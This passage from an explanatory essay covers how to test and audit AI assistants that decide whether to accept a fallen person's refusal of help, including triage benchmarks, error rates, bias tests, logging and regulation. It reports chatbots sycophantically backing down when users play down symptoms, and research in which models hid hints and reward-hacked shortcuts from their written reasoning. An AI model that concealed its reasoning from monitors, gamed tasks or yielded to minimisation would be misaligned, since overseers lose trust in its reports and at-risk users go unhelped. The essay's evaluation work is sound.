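| Original wording | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
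| Everyday language | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Everyday language | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

In every "missed" emergency behind the 50% figure, the answer advised seeing a doctor the same day, so the figure supports the original study less than it appears to. Most of these answers added a condition, such as going to the emergency department if a blood test result was high. The grading scale had no letter for that, so it counted as C, which meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

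The 51.6% figure depends on two illnesses, so it is not a general failure rate for health chatbots. A doctor who checked a sample of the answers also doubted that the asthma patient needed an emergency department. However, Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, and they did not account for how it responded when someone played down the symptoms, the finding most relevant to refusals.

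The forced choice is also less artificial for a home assistant than for a chatbot, because the home assistant eventually either rings the neighbour or doesn't. Advice such as "go to hospital if your headache gets worse" relies on the woman to monitor herself, and she may be losing the ability to do that. A fair test would let the assistant ask questions first and then score what it does.

#### Confident mistakes

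An assistant could hand a case to a human whenever its confidence was low, if low confidence reliably marked the cases it was likely to get wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 psychiatric cases, asking for an urgency level and a confidence rating. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, with a confidence interval from 1.8% to 15.9%). They rated their confidence as high in all 23, but also in 95.6% of all answers, so the rating would be useless for deciding which cases a human should see.

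Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 rated the case as too urgent. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases more. The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency fairly well and mainly differed in where they set the thresholds between levels. When the researchers adjusted those thresholds for each chatbot, accuracy improved and the chatbots caught no fewer emergencies. This supports keeping the thresholds in ordinary code, where a developer can correct them without retraining the model.

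Newer chatbots were not consistently better than older ones from the same company. In the missed emergencies, the chatbots often identified that the person was getting much worse but assigned a lower level of urgency because a textbook sign, such as active suicidal intent, was absent. An assistant might make the same mistake with a woman who has no headache yet.

#### Newer models and longer conversations

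*PatientAgentBench*, published in July 2026, tested models up to GPT-5.5. Even weak models reliably escalated obvious emergencies, but the share of cases triaged well ranged from 32% to 88% across models. The same model would question one patient thoroughly and act too early with the next. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it triaged. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on safety and workflow but passed only 36% of cases on triage, fewer than a smaller model in the same family.

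*SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three health chatbots already in use on WhatsApp in Kenya, South Africa and India. Another model played the users, whose habits and excuses local staff had checked against real conversations. The chatbots recognised emergencies at first but backed down when the user minimised them, much as models do in the sycophancy benchmarks. In Kenya, the advice to seek emergency care initially remained in place in two of nine such scenarios. After four rounds of changes to the prompts and surrounding software, it remained in place in all nine.

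That is encouraging, although the developers had been fixing failures found by the same kind of test. A chatbot can also pass such a test too easily. One repaired chatbot in South Africa refused seven times to tell a mother that her child, who had signs of meningitis, could wait until morning, but it never recommended anything more urgent than a clinic or pharmacy "soon".

### A test for refusals

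In all these tests, the safe answer is to hold firm or send the person to a doctor. A test for refusals also needs cases where the assistant should leave the person alone. It should independently vary whether the person can make the decision, how dangerous the situation is, and how she words her refusal.

Each fictional person needs a script of answers, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend for triage tests generally. For example, the script includes her reply to "What could happen if nobody comes?" The assistant receives that reply only if it asks, so the test also identifies assistants that never check. A simulated phone records whom the assistant calls.

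The earlier decision rule, with its original values, gives these target actions:

| Her answers | 10% chance of an emergency | 50% chance of an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible (7% chance that she lacks capacity) | Accept the refusal | Accept the refusal |
| Confused (64% chance that she lacks capacity) | Call the neighbour | Call an ambulance |

In the top right cell, the assistant should also explain the danger honestly and check again soon. If the testers write each of the four combinations in four styles (polite, curt, angry and long-winded), each scenario has 16 versions. Twenty scenarios, including some about breathlessness, low blood sugar and alcohol, would make 320 conversations. The style should not change the assistant's action.

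Testers should add other details that ought to make no difference. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that when a patient described suicidal thoughts and a method, ChatGPT Health's alert for people at risk of suicide appeared in all 16 conversations without medical measurements and in none of the 16 with them.

#### Scoring the two errors separately

A single accuracy figure would conceal what matters most. The test should report two rates:

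- Override rate = overrides of people who can decide ÷ all refusals by people who can decide.
- Abandonment rate = refusals accepted from people who cannot decide and need help ÷ all refusals by such people.

Suppose three assistants take a test with equal numbers of both kinds of people, and each gets 80% right. The last two columns apply their error rates to 1,000 real refusals. As in the earlier example, 86 of these come from people who lack capacity, and we assume for simplicity that all 86 people need somebody to come.

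| Assistant | Override rate | Abandonment rate | Capable people overridden | Impaired people abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential | 2% | 38% | 18 | 33 |
| Balanced | 20% | 20% | 183 | 17 |
| Protective | 38% | 2% | 347 | 2 |

The protective assistant would leave 31 fewer impaired people alone than the deferential one, but it would make 329 more unwanted calls. Which assistant is better depends on how bad each error is, and *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) points out that triage models generally make this trade-off without anyone having specified it. A developer who publishes only the 80% figure hides the trade-off.

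*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) proposes scoring triage tools on more than urgency, including the relevance of their questions, how easily a patient can understand them, and the summary they pass to clinicians. A refusal test could similarly score whether the assistant told the woman the truth about her risk and whether its message to the neighbour or crew was complete.

#### Running the test

The same model can give different answers to the same conversation, so each conversation needs several runs. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) also advises fixing the model version and setting the pass mark in advance. Running each of the 320 conversations five times makes 1,600 runs. The developer should repeat them after every update, since successive versions of one model detected fewer and fewer falls with an unchanged prompt.

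Experts will disagree about some of the target actions. In the psychiatric study, pairs of clinicians chose the same urgency level only 63% of the time. Both triage studies therefore accepted either of two adjacent levels in borderline cases. A refusal test could similarly accept either "ask again" or "call the neighbour" when its panel is divided.

After that, the assistant can run silently at a monitoring centre. It processes real calls and records what it would do, while human operators make the decisions. This tests it on accents and background noise, such as televisions and barking dogs, that the test scripts left out, without putting anyone at risk.

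### Does the verdict depend on who she is?

To check for bias, testers can change one detail about the person in a conversation and keep her words the same. They should then compare the assistant's estimates across the two versions, looking at her capacity and the danger separately. Changing her age from 52 to 82 can reasonably raise the estimated danger of a fall, but it shouldn't lower the estimate of her capacity when she gives the same sensible answer.

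Under the compromise described earlier, a dementia diagnosis may lead the assistant to ask a person more questions. But if she answers them all well, adding "dementia" to her profile should not lead the assistant to call for help.

Auditors need recordings rather than text to test whether accent or disability affects the assistant's judgment. People with different accents, and people whose speech is slurred by cerebral palsy or an old stroke, could read the same refusal aloud. If the judgment changes between speakers, the auditor should check the transcript first, because the speech recognition may have failed before the model made its judgment. Some people type or use a device that speaks for them, and the assistant should not count their long pauses against them.

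Suppose testers add a dementia diagnosis to 200 conversations with capable people. The assistant's verdict stays the same in 185, changes from accepting the refusal to overriding it in 12, and changes the other way in three. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the 15 changes. If the diagnosis made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time. So the diagnosis probably affects the verdict, and with it the assistant overrides a net nine more refusals in 200. Running some unchanged conversations twice would show how often verdicts change by chance.

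A test that finds no significant difference doesn't prove that an assistant is fair. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of urgent and emergency cases when the patient was Black and 14.3% when the patient was white. That gap could easily be chance, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.51 to 7.53, so the study could not rule out a large bias against Black patients or a smaller one in their favour. The cases were typed, so the study did not test whether a patient's voice affects triage.

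### What an incident log must hold

Once the assistant is in use, an auditor needs enough information to reconstruct a particular incident. Ambulance records of refusals often lack even a note on the patient's capacity, but software can record the details of each incident automatically.

| What the log holds | What the auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings until she is up or help arrives | Whether she really got off the floor |
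| Both sides of the conversation, with sound if she has agreed to it | Whether the transcript is right and her speech was slurred |
| Each estimate of capacity and danger, and the evidence for any change | Whether the model gave way to mere repetition |
| Every call attempted, with its time and result | Whether a poor outcome came from the judgment or from a failed call |
| The versions of the model, prompt and code, and her advance instruction | Whether the same thing happens when the auditor reruns the incident |
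| What visitors found, and how she was later | Whether the decision turned out well |

Auditors who read only the conversation can misjudge why an assistant failed. Mittal and colleagues found that several failures in which the model seemed to back down were caused by the software around it. In one, the chatbot had correctly raised the alarm about a new mother's blood pressure, but the software closed the session when she sent a polite reply. In another round of tests, a fault stopped one version of the chatbot from sending any alerts. Retraining the model would not have fixed either problem.

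A log like this is also a detailed record of someone's worst nights in her bedroom. The company should store the audio separately, delete it after the review and tell her who has listened to it.

### Why accepted refusals hide errors

A clinician should review every override, because each one sets aside somebody's stated wishes. Overrides also come with evidence. A neighbour or a crew has been to see the woman, and she can complain the next day if she didn't need them. (It may still be hard to tell whether she could decide at the time, since a confused person can recover before anyone arrives.)

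After an assistant accepts a refusal, usually nobody visits to check on the person. If a woman who has fallen refuses help, then gets up and goes to bed, the log shows a successful outcome. If she dies of a brain bleed a week later, her family and doctor may never connect it with that night, and the company may never hear of it. Suppose an assistant accepts 900 refusals, 18 of them from people who needed help, and four families complain. The company's records would show an error rate of 0.4%, when the real rate is 2%.

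This also distorts the assistant's development. If engineers adjust it to reduce the errors they can see, they will mostly reduce unwanted calls, and more people will go without help they need. User ratings encourage the same change. Mittal and colleagues note that someone who has just played down a symptom will find a reassuring reply helpful.

#### Sampling and follow-up

Reviewing every accepted refusal would be expensive, and most follow false alarms. A sample should include all the close decisions and a random selection of the rest. Suppose the assistant accepts 1,000 refusals in a month, 100 of them close to the threshold. Clinicians review those 100 and a random 100 of the other 900, and find five errors in the first group and one in the second. Each reviewed case in the second group represents nine, so the estimated total is 5 + 9 = 14 errors, or 1.4%. Dividing the six errors found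 by the 200 reviews would give 3%. The estimate of 14 is rough because nine of those errors are extrapolated from a single case.

Like the people who label training dialogues, the reviewers should judge each decision before they learn how the night ended.

The company could learn the outcome by ringing the woman the next morning and again a month later, because bleeding around the brain can take weeks to cause symptoms. She should agree to these calls when she sets up the assistant. People who don't pick up are the most important to trace, because some of them will be in hospital or dead, so the company also needs permission to ask a relative or doctor.

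A death within a month of a refusal doesn't show that the assistant was wrong to accept it, since some patients in Snooks and colleagues' trial died within a month even though an ambulance had come. Auditors would have to compare outcomes after accepted refusals with those of similar people who were visited.

### No failures in 300 cases

An assistant that abandons no one in 300 refusals by impaired people could still have a real abandonment rate of about 1%. At that rate, about one in 20 sets of 300 cases would contain no abandonments, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

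More generally, the highest failure rate r that is still plausible after n cases without a failure, at the usual 95% level, satisfies:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

If the assistant has no failures in n test cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate, r, is about 3 ÷ n when r is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is about 10% with 30 cases, and 0.1% with 3,000. With 300 cases, a single failure raises it from 1% to about 1.6%.

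The rule assumes that the cases are independent, and test cases often aren't. ChatGPT Health missed none of the 128 classic emergencies, which suggests a failure rate of at most 2.3%. But those were eight descriptions in 16 versions each. If the versions of a description always succeed or fail together, there are effectively only eight cases, and the limit is 31%. The right limit is somewhere between the two. Similarly, 300 refusals made by rewording 20 scenarios may prove little more than 20 would.

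Real refusals by impaired people accumulate slowly. Suppose 5,000 people use a company's assistant, each falls once a year, the detector catches 80% of the falls, and in half of those cases the person says they are fine. That makes 2,000 refusals a year. If the person lacks capacity in 5% of them, the company gets 100 such cases a year and needs three years to reach 300, by which time it will have replaced the model several times. Companies would learn much faster by pooling their incidents.

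### Can an auditor trust the model's reasons?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor will want to read it because it may show that the model misheard a word or forgot about the blood thinner. But a model can also leave out what actually influenced it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by adding hints to test questions and checking whether models that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, mentioned the hints it used only about a quarter of the time.

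Training can make this worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms connected with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

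This run was small, was not part of any product, and involved cheating on tasks rather than medical judgments. But in a comparable run where the penalty was applied without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence in the first run.

A developer who finds that a home assistant calls for help too readily when a profile mentions dementia could easily make the mistake of penalising any reasoning that brings up the diagnosis. The model could then stop mentioning dementia but still override people who have it. The developer should base the penalty on the change in verdict between paired conversations, one with the diagnosis in the profile and one without, and not on the reasoning.

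*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) advises treating a model's written rationale as supplementary evidence, and says that testing whether the rationale is faithful requires changing the evidence given to the model and observing what it does. An auditor can do this with a stored incident. If the model wrote that it rang the neighbour because a woman on the floor thought she was in bed, the auditor reruns the conversation with her correctly saying that she is on the floor. If the model still rings the neighbour, something other than her mistake probably led to the original call.

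Even an assistant that reasons honestly can recommend the wrong action. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), ChatGPT Health identified early warning signs of respiratory failure in an asthma case but still advised the patient to wait.

### What regulators require

American and European rules depend heavily on what a company claims its product is for. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A smart speaker that tells a user whether her head injury needs an ambulance probably qualifies, though one that offers to ring a neighbour after a fall may not. The FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and decision-support software in January 2026, but the legal exemption for decision support still covers only tools for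 health professionals.

Makers of medical devices must run a quality system, under rules that changed on 2 February 2026. They normally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that the device may have caused. Most moderate-risk devices need FDA clearance before sale, and a significant change needs new clearance unless the FDA has authorised a plan for the change in advance. This matters for an assistant built on another company's model, because that model may change every few months. An assistant that isn't a device is mainly subject to consumer-protection and state law.

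Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an independent assessment before sale. Its maker must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has also required companies to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. The Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems require risk management, testing for accuracy, human oversight and automatic logs, which companies must keep for at least six months. In 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these stricter rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices.

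None of these rules specifically requires a company to follow up when its assistant accepts a refusal. The duty to report a death begins when the company learns of it, so a company that never calls the next morning to check on the person will learn of, and report, very few deaths.
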